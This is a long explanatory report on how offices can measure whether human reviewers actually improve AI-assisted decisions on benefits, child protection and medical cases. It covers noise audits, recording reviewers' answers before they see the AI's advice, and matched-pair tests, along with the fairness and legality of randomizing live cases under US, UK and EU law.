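Scoring reviewers on planted cases can also reward the wrong reviewers. Suppose an AI gives wrong advice on 60 of every 1,000 claims. One reviewer overrules 90% of the wrong advice and 10% of the right advice, while another overrules 60% of the wrong advice and 1% of the right advice.

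| | Mistakes corrected | Mistakes added | Net change in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious reviewer | 54 | 94 | 40 more |
| Selective reviewer | 36 | 9 | 27 fewer |

If the office planted only claims with wrong advice, the suspicious reviewer would score 90% and the selective one 60%, although only the selective one improves decisions. The office should therefore also plant claims with correct advice.

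Even then, the result measures how well reviewers handle the planted claims. If the AI's real mistakes are subtler and the selective reviewer catches only 20% of them, the reviewer corrects 12 mistakes and adds nine, so the net reduction in errors falls from 27 to three. Copying real mistakes that auditors found in old claims would make the test more realistic, but it would still leave out mistakes that the auditors missed. The office still needs an audit holdout to learn how much reviewers contribute to real decisions.

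### Who can check the results

A holdout has a similar weakness if the office treats a reviewer's verdict as the truth. Suppose that 20% of the requests DWP's model flags are fraudulent, compared with 4% of a representative sample, which makes the model five times as effective as chance. If reviewers catch all the fraud but also refuse 5% of honest people, they will refuse 24% of flagged requests and 8.8% of the sample, and the measured ratio will be only 2.7. Mistakes that the model shares with reviewers raise the ratio instead. DWP trained the model on the outcomes of earlier requests, so if those outcomes reflected reviewers' prejudices, the model may have learned to flag the people whom reviewers tend to refuse. The published 2.9 could therefore be too low or too high.

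Outsiders would need more data to tell. DWP withholds the model's design, its training data and the scale of its use, under an exemption in freedom-of-information law. Some of this secrecy is sensible, since a detailed description could help fraudsters avoid detection, but it makes the department's assurances hard to test. In IMA (2026), a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in the UK reports that information from DWP satisfied it that nationality isn't a risk factor in the model. The information was classified, so the watchdog couldn't publish it. The model could still flag foreigners more often because of other details that tend to differ between them and British nationals. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* says the department went to court to try to keep details about the risks in the model's data secret.

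Canada has similar limits. IRCC keeps its tools' rules secret to prevent fraud, and Das and colleagues found that many of the documents behind the official assessment aren't public. Canada's National Research Council reviewed and praised the visa model's methods, but Nalbandian points out that the council is itself part of the government and recommends an outside review.

Both departments could make their checks more useful without revealing how their models work. DWP could publish how many low-risk requests it sent to reviewers, what share they refused in each risk group, and how much refusal rates varied among reviewers, without naming anyone. IRCC could publish its agreement rate each year, along with the number of applications behind it. A fraudster would learn little from these figures, but researchers could work out what the 2.9 means and whether the 99% has changed since 2020.

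## Measuring the human part without randomizing live cases

Random routing, randomized withholding and audit holdouts all change how an office handles real people's cases, and there is a good argument that many offices don't need them. Staff can judge old files, where nobody stands to lose money or liberty and the office may already know the right answer. Several people can judge the same file, which rarely happens in live work. Reviewers can also write down their own answer before they see the AI's advice, which gives the office a comparison on every case instead of a random share. These methods are cheaper than live randomization, and for some questions they are also better.

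### Giving everyone the same files

In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) discuss cases like two judges in the same courthouse who give different sentences for the same crime. They measure such differences with a *noise audit*, in which several people judge the same files independently.

Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019) quotes Kahneman's account of the insurance company experiment that got him interested in the subject. The company wrote realistic cases about insuring financial firms against fraud, and 50 specialists priced them. The experiment measured disagreement between any two specialists as the difference between their prices divided by the average of the two. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* gives the median difference as 55% for underwriters, who set premiums, and 43% for claims adjusters, who set payouts.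 At 55%, one underwriter might ask for $725 and another for $1,275. When the researchers asked 828 executives in various industries how much variation they expected in expert judgments, the median answer was 10%.

In a noise audit, all reviewers decide the same claims, so nobody can look strict just because they drew weaker ones. The audit therefore needs far fewer decisions than random routing to measure variation between reviewers. It also shows when reviewers with equal refusal rates refuse different claims. A benefits office could have its 20 caseworkers decide the same 30 old claims, which takes only 600 decisions.

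Reviewers would have to decide alone. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony explains that if the boss gives an opinion first, everyone else drifts toward it. Kahneman adds that case conferences could also serve as noise audits, but one person usually prepares the case and the others converge on that person's view.

Like random routing, an audit doesn't show who is right. Caseworkers also know that a mistake in the audit won't hurt any claimant, so they may rush. Or they may take more care than usual because a manager will see the results. An audit could miss a caseworker who reads old files carefully but approves live claims without reading them.

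### Writing down an answer before the advice appears

The office can instead collect unaided judgments on real claims. The caseworker enters a decision, the system saves it and shows the AI's advice, and the caseworker then makes the final decision. With made-up results for 1,000 claims:

| First answer | Final answer | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the AI's | Same as the AI's | 795 |
| Same as the AI's | Different from the AI's | 5 |
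| Different from the AI's | Same as the AI's | 145 |
| Different from the AI's | Different from the AI's | 55 |

Caseworkers matched the AI on 80% of claims before they saw its advice and on 94% afterwards, the same rates as in the earlier example of randomized withholding. In that example, the office could only estimate that between 14% and 26% of decisions changed. With decisions from before and after the advice on each claim, it can list the 150 that changed.

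Auditors then have far fewer claims to check. To detect a fall in errors from 6% to 5%, randomized withholding needed 16,300 claims, and auditors had to establish the right answer to all of them. If the advice changes one decision in 20, the office would need, by a similar calculation, about 3,900 claims with a recorded first answer. Auditors would have to check only the 200 or so where the answer changed, because the advice made no difference to errors on the rest.

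All this depends on the caseworker's first answer being the one they would have given if no advice were coming. A caseworker who knows that advice is coming may enter a careless guess, which would make the advice look more useful than it is. Another may ignore good advice because they don't want to change a written answer. Researchers have tried asking people for their own decision first to keep them from relying on AI too much or too little. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova describe the results as mixed in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*.

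A second look can also change an answer without any help from the AI. In *(De)Noise*, Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues (2024) had 643 people online estimate the prices of New York apartments and then review their estimates. Some reviewed them one at a time with no help. Compared with that group, people who saw a machine's estimate changed more of their answers, became more accurate and agreed with each other more. There were similar but smaller effects among people who saw no machine estimate and only compared pairs of apartments that they had ranked differently from most people. An estimate of the machine's influence based only on answers before and after the advice would have included whatever people corrected by looking again.

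Asking caseworkers for a first answer also takes time. If a caseworker needs 12 minutes for a claim alone and eight with the advice, asking for a first answer on all 1,000 claims a month would use up about 67 hours that the AI was supposed to save. Asking on a random tenth would use up fewer than seven. The office could then compare final decisions on those claims with decisions on the rest, to see whether writing an answer first changes what people decide. This does randomize live cases, but caseworkers still get the advice on every claim.

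### Experiments with professionals

A controlled experiment on old cases can vary information that nobody would withhold from a real patient's doctor. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. They always showed the X-ray and randomized whether the radiologist also saw the AI's estimate of how likely each condition was, the patient's clinical history, both or neither.

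The researchers used three designs because each had a weakness. Most radiologists read different patients under each of the four conditions, which avoided repetition but meant that none of them read the same patient with and without the AI. A second group read every patient under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the earlier ones. A third group read each patient without the AI and then with it, like the caseworkers who write down an answer first. This third design can't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of a second reading, but the other two can, and the researchers found no sign in those two that the order of readings affected quality.

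Agarwal and colleagues averaged the opinions of five experienced chest specialists to decide what counted as correct. Every patient had an expert answer whatever the original doctor had decided, so there was no selective labels problem. But the study measured agreement with experts, who can be wrong.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its estimates moved the radiologists' answers toward them but didn't make those answers more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI didn't have, did. The AI's estimates improved the radiologists' accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and reduced it when the AI was unsure, and the two effects roughly canceled out.

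Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight. In the model that best fits their answers, the AI's evidence gets a weight of 0.26 and their own gets 0.88, where 1 is full weight. They also treated the AI's estimate as independent of their own, although both were based on the same X-ray. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist notices a shadow and puts the chance at 40%, and the AI's estimate is 20%. Since 20% is twice the usual rate, the radiologist takes it as further evidence and goes above 40%. But the AI's estimate probably already includes the same shadow, with less weight on it, so the radiologist should perhaps have gone below 40%. Unless training can correct these mistakes, the researchers would give most cases to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone.

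A live trial could have shown that the AI made no difference on average, but the reason would have been hard to find, and there would not have been an expert answer for every patient. The low stakes of the experiment don't seem to have made participants less accurate. They were about as accurate as the radiologists who had originally diagnosed the same patients, and a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. But they were paid professionals doing something close to their normal remote work, so this may not hold for caseworkers who fit a few old files around their usual work.

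Published experiments can only partly replace an office's own, because few of them show whether the person adds anything to the AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) uses AI agents to keep a running summary of experiments in which people work with generative AI. By October 2026 it covered 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by about half a standard deviation, but worse than the better of the two working alone by about a third. Only 171 of the results could support the second comparison, because the other experiments never measured the AI by itself.

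The results also differ so much that the average is a poor guide to any one office. Vaccaro and colleagues attribute more than 90% of the variation to real differences between experiments rather than chance. They add that these averages don't establish how working with AI affects people's skills over time.

### When the AI breaks by accident

Sometimes a fault creates a test that nobody could have run on purpose. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave its child protection hotline a tool that scored each report from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk of foster care was high enough, the tool flagged the case, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. The county later discovered that some of the database searches behind the score had wrongly returned zeros, so workers had sometimes seen the wrong score.

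*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), the first version of the study mentioned above, compares the scores that workers saw with the scores they should have seen. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the others. They seem to have been right, because after an investigation the county offered services in more than half of the cases with a score that was too low, compared with 15% of the others. Workers investigated 66% of all flagged cases, but 57% of those that the tool had flagged by mistake.

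Fogliato and colleagues found that the fault depended partly on the features of the case, so it wasn't random, and the families with wrong scores may have differed from the rest in other ways. That matters little for the main finding, since workers who blindly followed the score would have treated families with equal scores alike. But it matters more for estimating how much a wrong score sways people. The later version of the study found hints that mistaken flags led to unnecessary investigations, but there were only 41 such cases.

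The workers could also still see the correct records, and many had learned the job before the tool existed. The study can't show whether workers who had always had the score would have noticed that it was wrong.

The county's records allowed one comparison between workers' decisions and the AI alone. After the tool arrived, workers investigated 62% of reports involving Black children and 53% of other reports, a gap of nine percentage points. If the county had investigated the highest-scoring cases at the same overall rate, the gap would have been 15 points. The comparison shows that workers changed who got investigated, but it doesn't show whether children were safer as a result.

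De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that it would be unethical to show wrong scores at random in real child protection cases. Planted test cases avoid that problem, but participants may recognize them. An office can't schedule an accidental scoring fault, and might not admit to one, but it can prepare by saving the advice each reviewer saw and the data behind it. Allegheny County never managed to reproduce its fault, so the researchers couldn't work out which wrong scores it would have given to earlier cases.

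### Testing whether people know something the AI doesn't

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, developed a test that needs only past decisions and their outcomes. It does use chance, but only inside a computer, long after the real decisions. For doctors who decide whether to admit patients to the hospital, it works like this:

1. Find pairs of patients who are identical in all the data that the algorithm uses.
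2. Toss a coin for each pair. If it lands heads, swap the two decisions, so that each patient gets the other's. Leave the outcomes as they were.
3. Count how many decisions are now wrong.
4. Repeat this many times, and see how often the shuffled decisions do as well as the real ones.

Suppose two patients match on every measurement. The doctor admits the first, who turns out to need urgent treatment, and sends home the second, who recovers. Swapping the decisions would make both wrong. If doctors knew nothing beyond the data, they would get such pairs backwards just as often, and swapping would make no difference on average. If the real decisions almost always beat randomly swapped ones, doctors must be using information the algorithm doesn't have.

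Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. Hospitals often assess such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, which combines nine facts such as pulse and blood pressure. Among 1,000 pairs of identical patients, swapping the decisions would have made the results worse in 42 pairs and better in two. It would have changed nothing in the other 956, because both patients got the same decision or had the same outcome. If the doctors had no extra knowledge, this split would be as unlikely as getting 42 heads in 44 coin tosses.

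Yet the doctors were less accurate than the score. They admitted 86% of patients, and 55% of their decisions were correct. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been correct for 60% of patients. It would have caught 98% of those who needed the hospital, while the doctors caught 99%. A manager who looked only at accuracy might have replaced the doctors and lost what they knew. For instance, the doctors may have asked whether the patient took blood thinners, which the score leaves out. The finding applies to any algorithm limited to the same nine facts, however sophisticated, but an AI that also read the doctor's notes would have to be tested separately.

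The test shows whether people know something extra, but not how much it improves their decisions. It is also hard to run when the AI uses a lot of data, because no two cases are identical. A benefits office whose AI reads every letter could instead pair claims with the same AI score, and test whether caseworkers add anything to that score. Auditors would have to check some of the refused claims too. The test can also mislead if the decision changes the outcome. For example, if a night in the hospital prevents a complication, the patient's good outcome will make the admission look unnecessary.

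### When live randomization is still necessary

For a benefits office, these methods can replace most live randomization. A noise audit can measure disagreement between caseworkers at least as well as random routing can, provided the caseworkers treat old files like live cases. Recording caseworkers' answers before they see the AI's advice shows which decisions the advice changes, and auditors can find out which answer was right by checking whether the claimant was eligible. The matched-pairs test can show whether caseworkers have any information that the AI lacks.

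Auditors can't do the same in a bail court, since they can't look up what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Randomly withholding scores from judges gets around this, because similar defendants whose scores were withheld go free. The Colorado child protection trial also needed a group of families without scores, because no expert could have worked out from a file how many hospital visits a different decision would have prevented. Offices that can't look up the right answer still need to randomize live cases if they want to know how the advice affects people's lives.

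Live cases are also the only place to see how people work under a real workload. An office that relies on first answers could check them by hiding the advice completely on a tenth of its claims. If caseworkers match the AI on 80% of claims in their first answers but on only 75% when they know no advice is coming, the first answers are a poor substitute for unaided work. At 1,000 claims a month, the office could detect a gap that size in about six and a half months and then show the advice on every claim again.

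## Whether leaving it to chance is fair and lawful

When an office randomizes how it handles live cases, a claimant's result can depend on chance. There are serious objections to this, but they are stronger against some designs than others. Using a lottery to choose who reads a claim is easier to justify than using one to decide whether anybody reads it.

### Treating like cases alike

Two people with the same illness and income apply for a benefit on the same day. A lottery sends one claim to a reviewer who refuses 17% of claims and the other to a reviewer who refuses 33%. If the second person is refused, the office owes them a reason, and a random number has nothing to do with their illness or income. *Towards ethical good practice in cash transfer trials and their evaluation* applies this argument to experiments that give money to some poor households and not to others. It is hard to justify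 paying only one of two equally poor households. In Kenya and South Africa, some people who lost such lotteries thought the result was unfair.

But the gap between the two reviewers exists whether or not the office holds a lottery. If it hands out claims by rota, the second claimant loses because of the day they applied, which is no better as a reason. A lottery gives both claimants the same chance of getting the lenient reviewer, prevents anybody from steering a claim, and lets the office discover the gap. (This reply is weaker where managers match cases to people's skills, as they did in Peru, because a lottery among all reviewers then takes something away from claimants.)

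However, discovering the gap in December doesn't help somebody who lost their claim in March. An office that measures a large gap and carries on as before is arguably behaving worse than one that never looked, since it now knows that some people's ability to pay their rent depends on luck. The office should therefore decide on a remedy before it sees any results. If the average reviewer refuses 25 claims in 100 and one reviewer refuses 33, the office can't tell which eight refusals are the extra ones, but a colleague can reread all 33. Those claimants then get a second review, though the colleague may conclude that the strict reviewer was right and the others are too generous.

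### Keeping a better process from people

An office usually buys an AI because it expects fewer mistakes. If it hides the AI's advice on some claims to run a test, it exposes those claimants to a process it believes is worse, while most of the test's benefit goes to future claimants. In the earlier calculation, a test that could detect a one-point difference caused between 48 and 82 extra wrong decisions if the AI helped.

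The usual answer comes from medicine, where doctors accept a randomized trial if there is *equipoise*, meaning real uncertainty among experts about which treatment is better. An office with a new AI can often truthfully claim the same uncertainty. Seeing the risk score made no significant difference to accuracy in Dane County, while a different score seemed to protect children in Colorado, and nobody could have predicted both results from the suppliers' marketing. A claimant may be better off when the AI's advice is hidden from the reviewer.

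Equipoise is harder to claim after a successful trial. Once an office has found that its AI prevents mistakes, it can't keep withholding the advice for a tenth of claimants by saying it doesn't know whether the advice helps. It would need a new reason for doubt, such as a major update to the AI or signs that reviewers have stopped reading. That is a reason to withhold advice for short periods after such changes rather than permanently. The office would then learn less about slow decline, which a permanent comparison group detects best.

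A *stopping rule* limits the harm if one process turns out to be much worse. The office can't check the results every week and stop when the difference looks significant, because repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm. With five equally spaced checks at the usual 5% level, that chance is about 14%. Medical trials commonly address this by stopping early only if the difference is more than three times its standard error. In the test that needed 16,300 claims, a check halfway through would stop the experiment if the error rates differed by more than about 1.5 percentage points. Somebody should also have the authority to stop the experiment after a single disastrous mistake.

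Urgent cases are the clearest candidates for exclusion. A family about to lose its home or a child in immediate danger shouldn't wait while an office tests a slower process. The office has to remove these cases before the draw, using information already in the file. If reviewers could remove a claim after noticing that the advice was missing, they would probably remove the hardest ones, which would make the claims without advice look easier than they were. Exclusion protects people only if the normal process is better than the one being tested. In the earlier example, the AI's advice added 20 errors per 1,000 claims, so excluding urgent claims from the test would have given all of them the worse process.

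A benefits office can also protect claimants with a second check. After a reviewer decides a claim without the AI's advice, the system compares the decision with the hidden recommendation. If they differ, a second person reviews the claim before the letter goes out. The office still uses the first decision for its measurements. If the office hid the advice on 100 claims a month and reviewers matched the AI on 80% of them, the second person would have 20 claims to read. Reviewers who know about the second check may become less careful, so their first decisions aren't a perfect measure of unaided work. The check also wouldn't suit a child protection trial that measures harm months later, because it would change the decisions whose effects the researchers want to study.

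### Consent and notice

Experimenting on benefit claimants without asking is worse than experimenting on an online store's customers, who can shop elsewhere if they object. Asking for consent would be the most respectful solution, but it would often spoil the comparison. If only people who trust computers agreed to take part, the office would learn only how its AI affects their claims. People might also be reluctant to join. *Study design factors influencing patients’ willingness to participate in clinical research* describes a survey in which patients were less willing to take part when researchers told them that nobody knew which treatment was better, although that uncertainty is what makes a trial ethical.

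Offices don't ask for consent when they buy an AI for everybody or change the staff rota, and those decisions can affect claimants as much as random assignment does. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) argue in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* that if an organization may impose either of two policies on everyone without consent, giving each to half the people takes away no more of their freedom.

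An office may not need claimants' consent, but it still owes them notice. Claimants can find out about a policy that applies to everybody and complain to a politician or a court, but they can't do that with an experiment they have never heard of. The office could say on the claim form that it decides some claims without AI advice to check how well the advice works, and publish the results afterwards. This would hardly affect the measurement, because claimants would have little reason to fill in the form differently. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* suggests telling people afterwards when advance notice would distort an experiment, and an office could do this if it had to keep some detail secret.

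Whether the office needs formal ethical approval often depends on whether the test counts as research. US federal rules define research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. Meyer and colleagues point out that hospitals often classify projects such as safety checklists as quality improvement, which puts them outside the rules on consent and ethics board review. Randomization alone may not turn such a project into research, according to *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale*.

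The distinction between research and service improvement is a poor guide to how much protection people need. Two offices could run the same test, one to improve its own service and the other to publish a paper, and their claimants would face the same risks. It would make more sense to ask whether anyone gets treatment outside the office's normal range. Deciding a claim without AI advice is normal if the office did it that way last year, but paying or refusing a claim that no person has read may not be. An office could ask a small panel that includes a claimants' representative to review any test that goes beyond normal practice, whether or not the office calls it research.

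Researchers can also compromise between asking everybody for consent and asking nobody. In some medical trials, they ask only after the random assignment. *Ethical Acceptability of Postrandomization Consent in Pragmatic Clinical Trials* reports that most people in an online survey found this acceptable, although they were somewhat less comfortable with it than their approval suggests. The imagined treatment was a common food supplement, so people might feel differently about a test that affected their income.

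### Do people object to experiments?

People may object to a fair experiment even when they would accept either of the policies it compares. Meyer and colleagues tested this in 16 studies with 5,873 people. In one scenario, a hospital director wants to prevent infections by reminding doctors of safety precautions. Some participants read that the director printed the precautions on doctors' badges, others that the director put up posters, and a third group that the director assigned patients at random to one or the other. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the badges 3.93 for appropriateness, the posters 4.35 and the experiment 2.74. The researchers found similar but usually smaller differences in most of the other settings, from driverless cars to teachers' well-being, and hospital staff reacted in much the same way as other participants.

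In another scenario, which resembles random routing, patients at a walk-in clinic see whichever doctor is free, and some doctors prescribe one blood pressure drug while others prescribe another. The drug a patient gets therefore depends on luck even without an experiment. People's preference against the experiment was about 30% smaller than when the scenario didn't mention this, but it was still substantial. In a second sample, the preference was much weaker and just missed statistical significance. In the four experiments where the researchers analyzed people's comments, 18% of those who read about an experiment complained that patients had not consented or been told, compared with fewer than 1% of those who read about a policy. The patients in the policy scenarios hadn't consented either.

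*Critical Condition* (Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn, 2019) reports six studies of experiments by companies and reaches a different conclusion. People found an experiment at least as acceptable as the worst policy in it. *Experimentation Aversion* (Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn, 2019) explains how a dislike of policies can look like a dislike of experiments. If 30% of people can't eat dairy and another 30% can't eat peanuts, a dessert with either one is bad for 30%, but choosing between the desserts by coin toss could upset 60%. The paper argues that researchers should therefore compare the experiment with the policy each person likes less. Meyer and colleagues had asked each person about only one option, so Dietvorst and colleagues estimated this comparison by pairing people's answers statistically. In the seven scenarios they reanalyzed, the experiments averaged 3.48 and the less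 favored policies 3.44, which left no sign of a dislike of experiments themselves.

Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, responded by having 1,955 people rate all three options:

| Scenario | Rating of each person's less favored policy | Rating of the experiment | Ranked the experiment best | Ranked the experiment worst |
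|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital safety checklist | 3.63 | 3.33 | 37% | 46% |
| Drugs at a walk-in clinic | 3.86 | 3.47 | 59% | 37% |
| Genetic testing | 3.65 | 3.17 | 23% | 55% |
| Retirement savings | 3.77 | 3.36 | 34% | 49% |
| Driverless cars | 3.31 | 3.62 | 42% | 31% |

In four of the five scenarios, the experiment scored below even the less favored policy, so the dessert explanation can't fully explain the low scores. But people disagreed sharply. In the walk-in clinic scenario, a majority thought the experiment was the best option, but its average score was low because many of the others strongly disapproved.

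Researchers continued to argue about whether people dislike experiments. Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb* describes seven further studies by Mazar, Elbæk and Mitkidis, who found the dislike when they copied one of the original studies exactly, but not in the six where they changed details such as the wording or the countries involved. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, replied that the six studies changed several things at once, so nobody could tell which change mattered, and that some measures in those studies did show the effect. Vogt, Heck and colleagues, in *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials*, surveyed 2,149 clinicians and 2,909 other people about medical and public health experiments. Depending on the scenario, between 28% and 57% rated the experiment below both alternatives,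 and between 6% and 35% rated it above both. They also cite separate work in which many people still objected when told that researchers would ask for consent, so a consent form may not prevent complaints.

Voters seem friendlier to experiments by governments. Dur, Non and colleagues (2024), in *Who's Afraid of Policy Experiments?*, surveyed 2,114 people who closely resembled the Dutch electorate. If a party they favored wanted to run many more policy experiments, 60% would approve and 15% disapprove. About a third agreed that unequal treatment was a concern, and a similar share worried about the lack of consent. Support was strongest among people without a firm opinion about the policy.

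None of these researchers asked about hiding AI advice or choosing a caseworker at random, and people who rate imaginary scenarios may react differently when it is their own claim. Still, the evidence suggests that an experiment would cause the most trouble if it let an AI refuse claims without anyone checking. Both sides of the dispute agree that people object to an experiment if they object to one of the policies in it. Many people would presumably accept a decision by a caseworker without AI, which is how offices worked for decades, but they may not accept a refusal by an AI that nobody checked.

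Publishing the results also carries a political risk. *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments* reports that Americans continued to support policy experiments after learning that a widely used program didn't work, but trusted the institutions that ran it less. The policymakers in the study became less keen on experiments. An office that discovers its reviewers add nothing to the AI should expect a similar reaction. Norwegian agencies interviewed for *Strengthening research preparedness for crises* found it easier to launch an uncertain program for everyone than to introduce it gradually so that researchers could study it.

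### The reviewers' objection

Reviewers have their own reasons to object. A caseworker with 20 years of experience may find that the office is calculating an error rate for them and slipping fake claims into their work. Managers could use bad results to discipline the caseworker or, if everyone's results are bad, to replace the whole team with the AI. Measurement could also weaken the independence some professionals need, since a judge who knows that somebody is counting may start to imitate the average. Because of this concern, France made it a crime in 2019 to use judges' names to compare or predict how they decide.

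Claimants have a strong interest in knowing whether reviewers catch mistakes, though, and measuring that seldom requires naming anyone. The office can use code numbers instead of names to calculate how much its reviewers differ, or how much they add as a group to the AI's work. Random routing also treats reviewers more fairly than the comparisons managers already make. A reviewer who gets all the disputed medical claims looks slow and inconsistent in an ordinary performance report, while a lottery gives them the same mix of claims as their colleagues.

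A promise never to look at individual reviewers would be hard to keep. If one reviewer refuses twice as many claims as anyone else, the office has a duty to the people whose claims that reviewer decides. Agreeing on exceptions with staff in advance would be more honest. For example, the office might identify a reviewer only when the difference is too large to be luck, and respond first with a second reader and training. It should also not use results from only a few dozen claims to decide pay or promotion, because chance alone can move those results by several percentage points.

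Secrecy is harder to resolve, because people may work differently when they know they are being watched. In *Peer Comparison or Guideline-Based Feedback and Postsurgery Opioid Prescriptions*, researchers emailed surgeons about their prescribing but didn't tell the comparison group that it was part of a study. An administrator's concerns led one surgical specialty at one hospital to refuse to have its members compared with their peers. An office can usually compromise by telling all reviewers that some cases are planted and roughly how common they are, but not which ones they are. Reviewers may then be more alert on every claim, which would make the test less accurate but probably wouldn't harm claimants.

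### What American courts have allowed

US courts have considered whether a government may treat some welfare recipients differently from others as an experiment. In the Second Circuit's *Aguayo v. Richardson* (1973), welfare recipients and others challenged two experiments in New York that required people to accept work or training in return for benefits. One covered about 25% of the state's cases in the main federal program for poor families, and the other about 2.5% of recipients. The challengers argued that imposing the rules on only some people violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

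The court disagreed. Welfare rules that don't discriminate on grounds such as race need only a rational purpose, and the judges thought that finding out how to improve the system was clearly one. They wrote that the Constitution doesn't force a state either to do nothing or to "plunge into statewide action". They also refused to second-guess whether the experiment needed as many as a quarter of the state's cases. They upheld the federal government's approval partly because the experiments were limited in duration and the government could end them.

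The state chose whole areas, so the court didn't rule on choosing individuals by lottery. Its reasoning would probably extend to that, because the court described controlled experiments as a legitimate method and accepted selection on a "random but rational basis". But the decision concerned a request to stop the experiments temporarily, and it binds federal courts only in New York, Connecticut and Vermont. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

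The court was more cautious about penalties. Under a statewide rule, people who challenged a work assignment and lost their hearing would lose benefits for 30 days, even if they then agreed to work. The judges worried that this would deter people from asking for a hearing, and blocked the penalty in both experiments until courts decided whether it was lawful. An office that tests its decision process should likewise leave the right to appeal untouched in every group.

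A later case shows that calling a program an experiment isn't enough to make it lawful. In *Beno v. Shalala* (1994), another federal appeals court overturned the government's approval of a California project that cut benefits across the state while a small comparison group kept the old rates. The court found no sign that officials had properly considered the objections, including that the cuts would hit people unable to work. A benefits office that wants its test to survive a lawsuit should record what it hopes to learn, which objections it considered and why it chose its groups.

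### Human involvement under UK law

In the UK, the main legal question is whether a person took part in the decision. Under rules that took effect on February 5, 2026, a decision is "solely automated" if it has no meaningful human involvement. Extra safeguards apply if such a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, as a decision about benefits normally would. The ICO, the data protection regulator, published draft guidance on these rules in March 2026. *Automated decision-making* (Leiu, 2026) summarizes the draft as requiring that the person be able to change the outcome before it takes effect, understand the system well enough to judge it, and consider the relevant facts. This must happen for every decision, so spot checks aren't enough, because they leave some decisions with no human involvement.

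Hiding the AI's advice raises no problem under this test, since a person then makes the whole decision. Random routing is also fine if everyone in the draw has the training and authority to decide. An audit holdout that skips human review does raise a problem, because each claim in it becomes a solely automated decision.

UK law doesn't forbid leaving some claims to the AI alone, but the office has to give those claimants information about the decision, let them argue their case, and provide a human review if they ask for one. These reviews can distort the measurement. People who lose are more likely to ask for one than people who win, so reviews would gradually remove the AI's refusals from the holdout and leave its payments in. To prevent this, the office would have to keep a record of the AI's original decision on every claim.

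The obstacle is bigger for disability claims because they contain health data. Leiu explains that a solely automated decision may use such data only under certain conditions, such as when the person explicitly consents, or when the law requires or authorizes the decision and there is a substantial public interest. Needing more cases for its statistics would not be enough reason for an office to add these claims to a holdout.

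The same test matters for an office that runs no experiments. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a report on automated hiring, describes a manager who receives job applicants marked red, amber or green. The manager studies the green ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. In the ICO's view, the rejections are solely automated even though a person clicked the button. Most employers it dealt with believed their managers were meaningfully involved, but they couldn't consistently show how they kept managers from relying too heavily on the scores.

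A benefits office where caseworkers approve 94% of the AI's recommendations without reading them would have the same problem. Randomly withholding the AI's advice could help the office detect this, because a large change in decisions without the advice would be a warning sign. But it couldn't prove that a particular claim got proper attention, and the legal test applies to each claim. Randomly checking some of the AI's approvals also doesn't make the unchecked ones human decisions. If an office finds that its reviewers aren't really involved, it has to change how they work or add the safeguards.

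The ICO closed its consultation on the draft on May 29, 2026 (ICO, 2026), and the details may change in the final version. According to *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (ICO, 2026), the regulator will withdraw the previous guidance once it has finished the new guidance, which it will also use to develop a statutory code of practice. The legislation itself requires meaningful human involvement, so that requirement doesn't depend on the draft.

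### Human involvement under EU law

The EU's rules are stricter about skipping human review. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by EU or national law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. A welfare office doesn't usually have a contract with claimants, and people who need the money can hardly consent freely. The office would therefore normally need a law that allows automated decisions before it could run an audit holdout without human review.

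The EU's highest court broadened the rule in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to lend. So it matters legally how much a score influences the people who see it. A lender could measure that influence by hiding the score on a random share of applications.

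Article 14 of the EU's AI Act adds requirements for the design of high-risk AI systems, which include those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. The design must let people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the temptation to over-rely on it, and disregard or reverse its output. The Act separately requires organizations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

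Randomized withholding fits these rules well, because a reviewer who sometimes works without the advice can more easily notice when it is wrong. Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a match before anybody acts on it when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, but it doesn't explicitly require a person to check every benefit decision. An office that skips review might therefore satisfy Article 14 and still break Article 22 of the GDPR. The Act also has consent rules for developers who test high-risk systems on the public before launch, so an early trial may need participants' consent even if a later one doesn't.

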